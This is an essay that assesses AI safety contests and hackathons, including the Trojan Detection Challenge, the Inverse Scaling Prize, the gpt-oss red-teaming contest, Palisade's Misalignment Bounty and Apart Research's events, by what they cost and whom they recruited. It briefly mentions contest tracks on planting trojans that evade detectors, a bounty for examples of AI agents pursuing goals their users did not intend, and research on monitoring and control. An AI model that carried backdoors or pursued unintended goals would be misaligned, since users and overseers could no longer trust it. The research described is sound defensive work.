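Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that the first challenge attracted 193 teams, 70 of which made a submission. Open Philanthropy provided the $50,000 in prizes. The organisers also invited first-place teams to speak at NeurIPS and co-author the paper on the results, which probably appealed most to academics. Sanctions prevented the organisers from sending money to Russia, but entrants there could still win the talk and the co-authorship. The rules for most tracks banned entrants from training extra networks with trojans in them, so that teams with a lot of computing power would not gain an unfair advantage.

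Seven teams took all 15 of the top-three places.

| Track | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting trojans | Exness | QCRI | HRI |
| Predicting what a trojan makes the network do | HRI | PurdueRutgers | Exness |
| Locating the trigger | HRI | PurdueRutgers | Exness |
| Planting trojans that evade detectors | Di Tang | NJUST | HRI |
| Final round, detecting the evasive trojans | Di Tang and IUB, tied | | Exness |

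At least five of the seven teams were probably academic. QCRI is a computing research institute in Qatar, NJUST is a university in Nanjing, and IUB is Indiana University's Bloomington campus. The PurdueRutgers team combined two published detectors from a research group with members at Purdue and Rutgers. Di Tang, who entered under a personal name, had published a paper at a 2021 security conference on detecting back doors. Exness is an online broker. The affiliation of HRI, which won two tracks, is unclear.

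The results table gives only team names, but about eight of the paper's 19 authors seem to have been contestants. Their email addresses include one each at Exness, Indiana and NJUST, and none is at an AI safety organisation.

The winners came mainly from academic security research, with at least one team from industry. Most of them were insiders if trojan detection counts as AI safety, but hardly any were under a narrower definition. Security researchers had studied back doors for years because an attacker could hide one in a model that other people download. The organisers also cared about a model that hides dangerous behaviour of its own, which is closer to what alignment researchers fear. Under either definition, the academics were already working on the contest's subject or something close to it, so the contest did not have to recruit them to it.

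The Exness team's win in the detection track is the best evidence that a scored contest gives outsiders a fair chance. The team calculated simple statistics from each layer of a network and fed them into a simple classifier. Its entry scored 99.98, compared with 50 for guessing and 73.7 for the best of the established detectors. A judge reading a 500-word summary of this idea might well have thought it too crude to work.

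One member of the Exness team may also have begun working with the organisers. Pavel Pleskov, who was probably on the team, co-wrote a 2023 paper with Mazeika, Hendrycks and others on making trojans harder to detect. But the organisers had used the paper's method to build the contest's trojans, so the collaboration may have started before the contest ended.

### Who won in 2023

The second challenge moved to language models. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) explained that each task would have a smaller and a larger model so that more people could take part. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), the hosting site's listing, shows 188 participants for the trojan task with the smaller model and 121 with the larger one. It gives a reward of $30,000 for each of the four tracks, but this is probably the total for all four, since the 2022 tracks each show the full $50,000.

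Most of these people dropped out. Suri's *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* gives final rankings of ninth out of 26 with the smaller model and seventh out of 16 with the larger one, so only about one registration in seven led to a ranked entry. Some of the others may have joined a team that entered under a single account, but counting registrations would still greatly overstate how many people did the work.

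Confirm Labs, a small research group, won the trojan task with the smaller model. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that the group also came second with the larger model and fourth in one of the misbehaviour tracks. Its members were probably closer to safety research than most of the 2022 winners, since they tried to use interpretability methods on both tasks and discussed how developers could test a model for weaknesses before releasing it. They would count as insiders if they were being paid mainly for such work at the deadline.

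Academic groups also did well. UCSC-VLAA, a research group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, took second place in both misbehaviour tracks with its code, *Redteaming Challenge*. Suri, who researched privacy and security in machine learning, got one of his improvements from his academic adviser.

Placing high in the trojan task meant little by itself. Entrants earned points for making the model produce the planted outputs, which nearly all the leading teams managed, and for recovering the exact triggers the organisers had used, which nobody did. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), whose author also took part, reports a best score of about 0.17 for recovering triggers, compared with 0.14 for random guesses. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) found the same gap between the two measures.

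The overall score seems to have been the average of the two measures. If so, nobody could have scored more than about 58.5 out of 100. Suri, who finished seventh and ninth, had passed 56 before his last improvement, so his score was probably within three points of the best. Confirm Labs lost two or three percentage points on the first measure because of a rounding problem it could have fixed. An employer who interviewed only the winners would have missed people who did almost as well.

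### Whether the entrants stayed

Confirm Labs stayed in the field for at least a while, though not on the contest's subject. The team described where it would start if it continued working on trojans, which suggests it had no plan to. It was more interested in whether attacks on language models could be written in fairly natural language, and was already investigating this. In February 2024 it published *Fluent dreaming for language models*, on finding readable text that strongly activates a chosen part of a model. The contest may have given the team some of its tools for this work, but its members were already capable researchers interested in the internals of models.

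Suri became a postdoctoral researcher and still works on security and privacy in machine learning. He enjoyed the challenge and learned more about getting round the safeguards of language models, but he did not change field. The 2026 work on robustness still used results from the challenge three years later. Entrants who wrote about the contest are easy to follow, but they are a poor sample of the several hundred people who registered.

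Most of the other entrants would be hard to trace. Mazeika (2023), in *TDC 2023 Update*, announced the winners and invited entrants to email the organisers if they wanted a team name on the rankings, so some had appeared without one. In both years the organisers asked for too little information about entrants' previous work to support a study of recruitment.

### What the Center for AI Safety thought the prize bought

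In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit directed by Hendrycks, commissioned a model to estimate the value of the Trojan Detection Challenge and several of its other programmes. The model treats each programme as if it had not happened yet, so its results are forecasts. CAIS did not track what the 2022 entrants went on to do.

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is roughly a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately altered inputs from fooling a model. For each participant, the model calculates:

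QARYs = type of researcher × ability × the sum over 60 years of (time spent on research × relevance of the topic × productivity × discount for later work × chance of still being in AI)

CAIS calculates this for the same participants with and without the programme. The difference is the benefit, which CAIS divides by the cost in millions of dollars to get the cost-effectiveness.

CAIS illustrates the formula with a hypothetical programme that costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers. Each researcher moves 1 per cent of their research from irrelevant topics to adversarial robustness for 60 years. If nobody retires or becomes less productive, each adds 0.6 QARYs, so the programme produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

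CAIS assumed a budget of $65,000 for the Trojan Detection Challenge, including $50,000 for awards and about $12,000 for fixed costs such as designing the contest. At roughly $300 per participant, this budget pays for just over 200 people. CAIS then weighted the participants by their jobs.

| Participant | Weight | Later research that the contest shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 10 | 2% |
| Research scientist | 1 | 2% |
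| Doctoral student | 0.1, then about 0.67 on average after the degree | 2% |
| Engineer | 0.1 | None |

Trojan research has a relevance of 10 in the model, meaning that CAIS values an hour of it as much as ten hours of work on adversarial robustness. CAIS assumed that the scientists, professors and doctoral students already spent half their research time on trojans. It gave the other half a relevance of 0.1, so their average relevance before the contest is 5.05. After the contest, the average rises to 5.15.

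That rise fits a shift to trojans of 2 per cent of the research they did on other subjects, rather than 2 per cent of all their research. Other subjects took up half of their research, so the shift raises the share spent on trojans from 50 to 51 per cent. This could mean that everyone changes their plans very slightly, or that one person in 100 changes subject completely. In the second case, the model assumes that a contest recruits about one in every 100 entrants who are researchers, and none of the engineers.

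With these inputs, the contest produces 26 QARYs. That is about six weeks of an average scientist's work for each entrant.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Paying a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
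| Paying a talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

In the model, the prize does better than paying a scientist because it reaches many people cheaply. The scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and switches entirely from irrelevant work to trojan research, but switches back when the money runs out. The contest's roughly 200 entrants barely change their plans, but the change lasts.

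The workshop and the social do even better, largely because more professors attend them. The social also costs only about $15 per person. But a social is much harder to expand, so CAIS did not conclude that it should replace its prizes with socials. It considered the model a decision aid and a starting point for discussion, and said it did not necessarily endorse every number.

### How much depends on the assumptions

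CAIS built up the estimate in stages, and the result for the prize changed greatly at each one.

| Assumptions included | QARYs from the prize | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every entrant shifts 1% of their research, as in the invented programme | 120 | 1,800 |
| Weights for each type of researcher | 45 | 690 |
| Relevance of trojan research and the assumed shift towards it | 360 | 5,500 |
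| Productivity, people leaving AI, and a discount for later research | 26 | 390 |

The weights for type of researcher lower the estimate for the prize because it attracted many engineers. The last stage cuts the estimate by a factor of 14, mostly because CAIS values research a year from now 20 per cent less than research today. CAIS argues that young fields tend to grow exponentially, so someone who joins early has more influence on how the field develops. Others think the most useful safety research will need more advanced models, in which case later work might be worth more. The discount hardly affects the comparison between the prize, the workshop and the social, because all three estimates fall by about the same factor.

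The choice of topic matters more. CAIS also modelled a hypothetical prize for research on "power aversion", which means making AI systems less inclined to seek power. The award was $15,000 smaller, and CAIS rated the topic ten times as relevant as trojans. This prize scored 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, about 25 times as much as the real trojan prize. The smaller award explains only part of the difference. The hypothetical contest also produces about 19 times the total benefit, probably because nearly all its entrants are moving from less relevant work, whereas half the effort in the trojan contest was already going to relevant work.

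But rating the topic means judging which research will make advanced AI safe, and people in the field disagree strongly about that. CAIS acknowledged that two plausible views of a topic's relevance could produce results that differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Someone who thought trojan research no more relevant than adversarial robustness would cut the scores of both the real contest and the funded scientist by roughly nine tenths.

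The assumed change in people's research is just as uncertain. CAIS asked people with experience of the programmes what they thought participants had worked on before and would work on afterwards, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. It said this was not a robust way to estimate such an important number, and recommended comparing participants' research records from before and after the programmes with those of a control group.

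Readers quickly noticed the problem. One examined the code for the NeurIPS social and found that the relevance of attendees' research rose by about 25 per cent in the model, or roughly half a QARY per attendee. This seemed a lot to the reader for one evening, especially as CAIS had counted anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes as an attendee. The reader wondered whether the organisers knew of an especially valuable collaboration that began there. The reader also suspected an error, because the code seemed to divide a total by 400 people when the average attendance in the model was about 312.

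Another reader asked where the estimates of people changing topic came from. One of the model's creators replied that they came from practitioners' beliefs, that the process was far from perfect, and that CAIS would prefer to survey participants before and after in future. They argued that the comparison between programmes didn't depend much on these estimates, because the assumed effects on researchers differed only by a factor of about two, while the cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20.

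The reader objected that the comparison would change if a workshop in fact changed 100 times as many people's plans as a social did, or the reverse. The reader also said that outsiders didn't know why the practitioners believed what they did, so CAIS could use the model to turn its intuitions into decisions, but the model was of little use to anyone else. This objection seems right. Nobody had measured the effects, and they are similar in the model because the people CAIS asked thought they were.

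A more important limitation for recruitment is that the model assumes all entrants have average ability and gives no extra value to the winners. It therefore treats a contest as a way to expose many people briefly to a topic, and leaves out the possibility of finding someone exceptional. By the model's figures, a talented scientist who works on trojans for a year is worth 84 QARYs, more than three times the benefit of the entire contest. If the challenge brought one such person into the field a year early, the estimate of 390 is much too low. If it brought in nobody, and the 2 per cent shift never happened, the only benefit was the work people did for the contest.

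CAIS's treatment of engineers also fits the 2022 results badly. It counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist and assumes that engineers never change topic. Under those assumptions, the Exness team, if its members were engineers, would have added almost nothing after the contest. CAIS may be right about the average engineer, but an organiser looking for talent wants to find engineers who would contribute more than the average.

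### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize asked for tasks that language models get worse at as they grow, although larger models usually do better. They ran two rounds in 2022 and published the results in 2023. Ethan Perez, who was already an insider in the field when he won an AI Alignment Award, helped to run the contest.

People could enter without the resources to train a model. They wrote at least 300 examples of a task, tested them on OpenAI's GPT-3 models and explained why the task mattered. The organisers then ran the examples on other companies' models, including some that entrants could not use. Judging therefore relied partly on test scores, although reviewers still had to decide whether a task was important.

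*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports 99 submissions, 50 in the first round and 49 in the second. Eleven won $5,000 each. The organisers had also offered a grand prize of $100,000 and five second prizes of $20,000 each, but decided that no entry deserved them, so they paid out $55,000 of a possible $250,000. One entry in nine won a prize, a better rate than in the AI Alignment Awards. First-round entrants received comments and results in time to improve their entries and resubmit them in the second round, and two of the four first-round winners updated their datasets.

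Seventeen people produced the 11 winning entries, and all of them became co-authors of the paper. At least some were doctoral students in mainstream language-model research, such as Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu at the University of Washington and Yuhui Zhang at Stanford. Such students may have valued a paper with researchers from New York University and Anthropic more than a share of $5,000. None of the 17 names appears among the winners of the AI Alignment Prize or the AI Alignment Awards, although one person entered as "The Floating Droid" and could have won either under another name.

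Tomasz Korbak was much closer to the organisers. He led a 2023 paper on using human preferences from the start of language-model training, written with Perez and Samuel Bowman, another organiser. He has since become a well-known safety researcher, and in 2025 was first author of a widely discussed paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. His win is little evidence that the contest recruited people into the field, because he was evidently working with people in it at about the time of the contest.

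The students are more interesting, since they could have spent their careers on language models without thinking about safety. But the organizers designed the contest so that students could enter without changing subject. Finding a task that a large model fails at is normal work in their field, and a winner could publish the result and return to other projects. Whether or not the students stayed in the field of AI safety, the prize probably got useful safety-related work from people who would not have written an essay about the shutdown problem.

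### Contests for finding misbehaviour

In 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new ways that its freely downloadable model gpt-oss-20b could behave badly. It ran the contest on Kaggle, a website where programmers and data scientists compete for prizes and rankings. This gave OpenAI access to many practitioners who might never have read an alignment forum.

Durner, a programming blogger who entered the competition, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that it received more than 600 submissions. Durner was among the entrants chosen to present their work at an online symposium afterwards. Fifteen teams of prizewinners and honourable mentions took part, joining during the working morning in the United States or the evening in Europe and India. Durner's favourite entry was by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., who tested their explanation by examining the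 model's internal activity and shared their code so that others could repeat the analysis.

One of the opening speakers who addressed the winners was Sam Marks, who had won $20,000 as a newcomer in the ELK contest less than four years earlier. It is too early to say whether any of the 2025 entrants will follow a similar path. Durner's account gives a good idea of the contest's reach, but it doesn't cover what the entrants had done before or planned to do next.

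Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a much cheaper contest that summer, the Misalignment Bounty. From 5 August to 9 September, it asked for examples of AI agents pursuing goals their users had not intended. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards, one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. The total of $3,750 comes to about $13 per submission, compared with about $560 for the Inverse Scaling Prize.

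Palisade's contest offered a small prize but attracted three times as many submissions as the Inverse Scaling Prize, perhaps because an entry took less work. Entrants wrote a prompt and packaged a small computing environment, and Palisade ran an AI agent in it. Palisade used another model to search the records for real misbehaviour, then its staff examined the examples, and about one submission in 33 won.

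Palisade mainly wanted to buy examples. It looked for ones that were technically credible, interesting to the public and easy to explain in two or three sentences. A good storyteller with modest technical skills might therefore beat a promising researcher whose example was harder to follow. The organisers published the submissions for others to study, but identified the nine winning entries by title, not author. Two of them are in a folder for "selected participants", who have numbers instead of names. Palisade may have approached these people itself, in which case even the open call relied partly on entrants it already knew.

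## Apart Research's weekend hackathons, 2022 to 2026

Apart Research, a small non-profit with remote staff, uses contests to choose people for further training, whereas winners of ELK prizes and AI Alignment Awards received money and then had to find their own way into the field. Apart's hackathons give entrants a weekend to produce a piece of AI safety research. The prizes are small, but the most promising entrants can go on to a few weeks of guided work and then to a fellowship of several months.

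### From a weekend to a fellowship

The hackathons began in November 2022 under the name Alignment Jam. *Join the interpretability research hackathon*, an announcement for one of the first events, invited teams of up to six people to study the internals of AI models, online or in London, Aarhus or Tallinn. Each team wrote a report for a panel of judges and could win up to $1,000. The organisers particularly wanted mid-career professionals but admitted anyone, including people who could not program, and supplied starter code.

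The format has hardly changed, but the events have grown. The first 13 hackathons attracted about 70 people each. In November 2025, Apart Research expected over 1,000 at one event, with more than $20,000 in prizes and 15 local groups meeting in person. Other events are still cheap. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 event with $6,000 in prizes, where more than 40 judges were to score the entries for novelty, impact, rigour and clarity.

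After a hackathon, Apart invites some entrants into the Studio to spend four to six weeks turning a weekend idea into a research proposal. The best entrants then join the fellowship and spend four to six months turning the proposal into a paper, with a research manager and free computing time. Apart ran only the fellowship at first and added the Studio in late 2024 to test projects with fewer resources before committing months of support.

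Apart starts with a weekend hackathon so that an engineer or a biologist can try research without leaving a job or moving to another city. It expects most people to go no further and prefers to concentrate its help on a few. Esben Kran, Apart's founder, estimated in 2025, without checking the records, that 30 to 40 per cent of participants were mid-career technical people. He also said that his staff spent most of their hours on the fellowship rather than the hackathons.

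### Five thousand participants and thirty jobs

By November 2025 Apart had run 45 hackathons and counted the following results.

| Stage | Number | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hackathon participants | over 5,000 | 100% |
| Reports submitted | 485 | |
| People in the Studio, since December 2024 | 45 | 0.9% |
| Fellows | 105 | 2.1% |
| Peer-reviewed papers by fellows | 22 | |
| Placements | 30 | 0.6% |

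The Center for AI Safety's model of its trojan contest assumed an effect equivalent to about one in 100 researchers changing subject. Apart's placement rate is lower, even though it includes people who would have entered the field anyway.

But the rate of 0.6 per cent is probably too low, because the counts seem to come from different dates. Apart Research had already reported 105 fellows and 22 papers in a fundraising appeal in mid-2025, when it had 3,500 participants and 26 placements, a rate of about 0.7 per cent. Roughly 1,500 more people joined within a few months, and few of them could have changed careers by November.

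Apart also does not say whether someone who enters three hackathons counts as one participant or three. If it counts every entry, and people enter two hackathons on average, the 5,000 participants are 2,500 people and the placement rate doubles to 1.2 per cent.

The number of reports has since risen quickly. A hackathon on AI manipulation in January 2026 drew over 500 participants from 26 countries, who submitted 70 projects, according to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues. Another hackathon in June drew 216 submissions. Together, the two events produced well over half as many reports as Apart had counted in its first three years, but most of the people who wrote them have not yet had time to move into a new career.

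### What a placement costs

Apart told donors in November 2025 that a hackathon with over 300 participants costs about $12,500 and that supporting one fellow costs about $5,000. Applying these figures to all the hackathons and fellowships it had run by then gives a rough cost per placement.

| | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathons | 45 | $12,500 | $562,500 |
| Fellows | 105 | $5,000 | $525,000 |
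| Both | | | $1,087,500 |
| Cost per placement | 30 | | $36,250 |

The Studio costs about $1,000 a person, so including it adds only $1,500 to the cost of each placement. These costs are averages for Apart's latest cohorts, and the small early hackathons presumably cost less. In an earlier appeal, Apart Research put the direct cost of a fellow at only about $3,000.

Dividing the whole organisation's budget by its number of placements gives a higher figure. In mid-2025 Apart sought $954,800 for the next 12 months, nearly three quarters of it for staff. It had made 26 placements in two and a half years, or about ten a year. At that rate, the full budget comes to about $92,000 per placement, and the $680,000 it had raised in the previous year comes to about $65,000. These figures are too high in one respect, because the same staff also publish research and advise governments. For example, a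 team from Apart wrote DarkBench, a test of whether chatbots manipulate their users, which a leading machine-learning conference chose for a talk.

All these figures divide the cost by everyone who found a job, including people who would have found one without Apart. BlueDot credited its 2022 course with redirecting at most 20 of the 105 people who entered the field after taking it. If the same share applied to Apart, it would have caused about six of its 30 placements, at a cost of roughly $180,000 each. Apart's actual share is unknown and could easily be higher, since a fellowship lasts months rather than the weeks a course takes. Even $180,000 might be worth spending if the person stays in the field for a decade.

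### A hackathon for an employer

Apart ran a hackathon with METR, Beth Barnes's evaluation organisation, over the weekend of 22 to 24 March 2024. METR tests whether AI systems could act dangerously without human help, which requires many realistic tasks, such as setting up a program that watches a chip seller's website and sends a message when chips become available. Apart Research's *Join the AI evaluation tasks bounty hackathon* invited people to write such tasks. Barnes gave the opening talk.

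METR paid for every piece of work that was good enough, rather than awarding a few prizes to the best entries. It offered $20 for an idea and $200 for a detailed specification, which took two to six hours to write. For a working version, it offered three times what a professional would earn by doing the task, plus a bonus, so a task that would take a software engineer ten hours could earn its author up to $4,500. Richardson had found no fair standard for paying every good entry in the Berkeley contest. METR could set one more easily because it knew what it needed and could run each task to see whether it worked.

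According to Apart Research's *From Idea to Impact*, more than 100 people took part in the hackathon and produced 230 new ideas and 28 working tasks. Apart Research says that Sami Jawhar joined METR's technical staff largely because of his project there. In its mid-2025 appeal, Apart Research describes a man who is evidently Jawhar as a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics.

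Jawhar stayed in the field. He, Wijk, Lin and others wrote the paper that introduced RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems on which METR compared AI agents with human experts. His Hugging Face profile also lists him as an author of METR's March 2025 paper on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

Of the people Apart names, Jawhar is the best evidence that a weekend alone can lead to a job. He did a research project with Apart only after the hackathon, so Apart's mentoring probably did not get him hired. The hackathon let METR's staff watch him do the kind of work they would hire him to do. But the account comes from Apart rather than from Jawhar or METR, and an experienced entrepreneur interested enough to spend a weekend on METR's tasks might have applied for a job there anyway.

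### Four people who credit Apart

Cameron Tice, who founded Geodesic Research, says that his life changed the moment he applied for an Apart hackathon. Geodesic studies the safety of models that reason in writing before they answer. Assuming he is the Marshall scholar of the same name, he had previously planned a career in medicine. Auburn University (2023) announced the scholarship in December 2023 and said he hoped to create better rehabilitation for people with addictions. Marshall Scholarship's *Cameron Tice* says he intended to take a master's degree in psychiatry at Cambridge and become a research physician. Within two years of the announcement, he was running Geodesic.

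Unlike most of the people BlueDot counted, Tice had publicly committed to another career, so he is more likely to have really changed direction. He would very likely have had a successful career without Apart, but probably in medicine. It is hard to be sure that the hackathon caused the change, because Cambridge's active AI safety community could also have recruited him.

Philip Quirke calls his time with Apart a "transformation". He went from working in IT with no experience of AI to leading research at Martian, an AI company, and wrote five papers and won $90,000 in grants along the way. He also managed research projects at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. His profile there, *Philip Quirke*, describes a long career as a software architect, analyst and coach who had managed teams of up to 30 people, so FAR.AI gained an experienced manager as well as a new researcher. A contest for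 students would have excluded him, and he would have found it hard to take an ordinary fellowship that required him to move.

Luke Marks (not the ELK winner Sam Marks) estimates that Apart's fellowship saved him a year and a half to two years on the way to becoming a research fellow at Anthropic. He apparently expected to reach a similar position eventually, so Apart would get no credit for him in a simple count of recruits. It would get a lot under Ryan Kidd's measure, which counts the years of work a programme adds. If Marks is right, $5,000 bought at least 18 months of extra research. But people find it hard to judge how their lives would have gone otherwise, and those who are grateful to a programme may overestimate how much it helped them.

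Zainab Ali Majid says all of her work in AI security "traces back" to Apart. She had studied physics at Oxford and spent years investigating hacks at the security firm Stroz Friedberg, according to MATS's *Zainab Ali Majid*. She is now a co-founder of Asymmetric Security, which uses AI to investigate attacks on computer systems.

A weekend contest seems to have had little to do with Majid's move. She was already thinking of changing to research when she met Jacob Haimes, who worked with Apart, on a BlueDot course. He told her that her security background was a strength, then asked her to join a team examining Meta's tests of whether language models can help hackers. The team found that some of the tests relied on mistaken ideas about how attacks happen, a problem that someone with her experience was likely to notice. Haimes later recommended her to Kran, who introduced her to a future co-founder,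 though she learned only afterwards that Haimes had recommended her.

Jawhar got his job through his hackathon work, while Marks credits the fellowship and Majid mainly needed a mentor and an introduction. Apart published these stories to raise money and chose people who had done well.

### Careers nobody tracked

Apart has twice admitted it does not know what happened to most participants. In 2023 it asked for $50,000 on Manifund in its proposal *Six-month support for a Program Manager*. When one of the donors, Yashvardhan Sharma, recommended following participants' careers, Kran replied that Apart hadn't had the capacity and that its information was "not comprehensive data at all". Two years later Apart said it had previously collected limited data on participants at local sites. Organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had told it about several career changes that it had not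 counted.

The number of former participants with jobs in the field is therefore probably higher than the 30 placements, though Apart may have changed fewer than 30 careers.

It is also unclear what Apart counts as a placement. Kran's 2025 list of alumni employers includes Google DeepMind, Anthropic and METR, but also AI for Animals and HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI products. In 2023 he mentioned people who got jobs at Apart itself. Some of these people may not be working mainly on AI safety.

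Kran also lists alumni who went on to MATS, ARENA and at least five other training programmes. Apart, ARENA and MATS can each fairly count a researcher who attended all three as a success, so adding their totals could count that person three times.

In 2023 Apart relied partly on a survey in which participants reported that a hackathon had raised their chance of a career in AI safety by 9.15 per cent. If this means percentage points, about 82 of the 900 people who had taken part by then would enter the field because of a hackathon. That is nearly three times the number of placements Apart had counted by November 2025, when it had had more than five times as many participants. If it means a relative increase, say from 20 per cent to just under 22 per cent, the number would be about 16. Even that would be impressive for 13 weekends, but nobody checked the predictions against what participants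 went on to do.

### The Global South hackathon

From 19 to 21 June 2026, Apart and local partners held a hackathon for people in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, with hubs in 17 cities where people could work together. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical safety, security, responsible AI or governance, and they submitted 216 reports. *AI Safety & Cybersecurity*, the listing for a warm-up event, gives the prizes as $6,000 for six winning teams and places in the fellowship for the top projects.

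The main organiser in Bogotá was Jose Gelves, a political scientist with a full-time job who had never attended a hackathon. In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Gelves (2026) describes how he prepared the event in six weeks, using AI agents to build a website and find people to contact. Messages to professors and local technology groups brought in nearly all the applicants. He also spent about $180 on LinkedIn advertisements, which produced one application.

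The event had about 40 places and 179 applicants. Gelves accepted around 60 of them, and 33 came. Of those, 25 submitted a report, working in 11 teams. He asked every applicant what problem they would like to work on and how they would begin, and gave priority to those who had already engaged with AI safety. He found that the answers predicted the quality of the reports better than credentials did, though he gives no figures.

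The election that Sunday kept some people away, and one of the strongest accepted applicants had to work at the polls. Another strong participant left partly because he could not tell whom to team up with. Gelves had not published a list of participants and thought one would have helped.

The Bogotá teams submitted 11 of the 216 entries, or 5 per cent, and won two of the six prizes and two of the seven honourable mentions. These results slightly exaggerate how well they did, because Apart reserved three of the prizes for Latin America. In the judges' ranking of all the entries, which is a better measure, six of the 11 Bogotá projects came in the top fifth. An average group of 11 would have about two there.

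Gelves concludes that newcomers produced globally recognised research in a weekend. Of the 33 people at the hub, 13 answered a survey beforehand. Two of them had published work on AI safety, and nine had at most taken a course or read about it. Most were therefore probably newcomers, but many had prepared, and Gelves had chosen them partly for that reason. The survey does not show which respondents were on the winning teams.

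The hubs as a group did no better than everyone else. The 17 hubs produced 129 of the 216 reports, based on the locations that teams gave.

| | Reports | Prizes | Honourable mentions | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá hub | 11 | 2 | 2 | 36% |
| The other 16 hubs | 118 | 0 | 3 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 87 | 4 | 2 | 7% |
| Total | 216 | 6 | 7 | 6% |

Four of the six winning teams worked outside the hubs. With so few prizes, the gap between the other hubs and everyone else could be due to chance, and the people who entered without a hub may have been more experienced. But the table gives no evidence that working alongside other entrants helps a team win, and it suggests that Bogotá's success came from something particular to Bogotá.

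The careful choice of participants is the more obvious difference, though mentoring may also have mattered. Gelves believed his was the only hub with expert mentors available all weekend, but the organisers in Mexico also had mentors throughout.

### Mexico and two campuses

*Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) describes hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara. The organizers spent three months preparing and held introductory talks before the event. Of the 106 people who registered, 65 took part, three of them online, and they submitted 19 projects. Most participants were students or early in their careers, and none had done research on AI safety.

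Many participants expected to build a product rather than investigate a question. The organisers discovered this on the first day, during a three-hour practice hackathon, so mentors had time to redirect the teams. One mentor said that by the end, participants could explain where their prototypes broke and what they had assumed.

One of the Mexican projects ranked in the top fifth of all submissions and four ranked in the top half. An average group of 19 would have had about four in the top fifth and nine or ten in the top half. Montalvo and colleagues thought previous experience mattered less than they expected. But the Bogotá hub chose people who knew something about the subject and ranked far better, which suggests the opposite. The hubs also differed in many other ways, and someone who learns what AI safety is over a weekend may gain more from it than someone who already knew.

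The Mexican hubs also cost less, at about $35 per participant compared with $104 in Bogotá. Universities and the government of Jalisco provided free venues in Mexico. In Bogotá, Gelves rented a house for three nights and spent almost half of his $3,430 on food for 40 people. Neither per-participant figure includes prizes, judging or the organisers' unpaid time. Ben West, who commented on the Mexican report, called $35 "extremely impressive". It is impressive as the cost of reaching someone, but the cost of recruiting someone depends on how many participants stay.

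An earlier event at Georgia Tech reached people with less interest in AI safety. The university's AI safety student group added a safety track to a general AI hackathon with about 350 participants. Yixiong, who co-directed the group, reports that 16 teams with about 50 members entered the track. Only six of their projects were solid and relevant, because teams could enter as many tracks as they liked and many did so without changing their projects. Most of the six came from people new to AI safety. He estimates that about 100 people engaged slightly with the subject and 20 engaged more seriously.

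Yixiong had hoped to find people who would never sign up for a safety hackathon. But at the general event at Georgia Tech, the safety track competed with tracks where people could use tools they already knew, and the main organisers showed little interest in it. He thought a stall on the first day would have doubled the number of good projects. Perhaps 20 of the 350 people there took part seriously in the safety track, while 25 of the 33 in Bogotá submitted reports. However, the Georgia Tech group may include more people whom no safety organisation would otherwise have reached.

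Beginners also do better with some problems than with others. In February 2023, a new AI safety group at UC Chile, a university in Santiago, held a similar event for about 40 students, most of whom had never heard of AI safety. The event offered the two problems from the AI Alignment Awards alongside easier ones. About three quarters of the teams, regardless of experience, first chose an Awards problem and quickly got stuck. The teams that came first and third instead ran experiments on honesty in language models.

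### Intentions and what happens next

After the Bogotá event, 14 of the 16 people who answered Apart's survey said they were trying to move into AI safety, and one more already worked in it. Gelves himself advised taking this result "with a pinch of salt".

Only 16 of the 33 participants answered the survey, and people who enjoyed a weekend are more likely to fill in a form about it. The share of all participants who wanted to enter the field could be anywhere from 42 per cent (14 of 33), if none of the other 17 did, to 94 per cent, if all of them did. Even if everyone had responded, the survey would not show how many had changed their minds, because Gelves doesn't report asking about career plans before the event. He favoured applicants who were already engaged with the subject, so some of the 14 were probably trying to enter the field when they applied.

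"Trying" is also a broad term: someone who reads job advertisements and someone who has applied to three fellowships could both say yes. A slightly firmer sign of commitment is that nine survey respondents were continuing their projects or starting related work. Five more planned to do so when they had the resources.

Gelves thinks that most of a weekend's effect comes from what happens afterwards. Since June he has held a picnic and one-to-one conversations with participants, sent them opportunities every day, and encouraged them to take BlueDot courses. One of the speakers discussed setting up a research group on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted. Gelves does this alongside a full-time job, and he thinks the hub is limited mainly by organisers' time rather than by talent or money.

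In Mexico, Apart selected one of the 19 projects for its fellowship, a project on how a middle power can protect its sovereignty over AI. That team gets several months of support from Apart that the other 18 teams will not. If its members later find jobs in AI safety and the others do not, the fellowship may be the reason, or Apart may have picked the strongest team.

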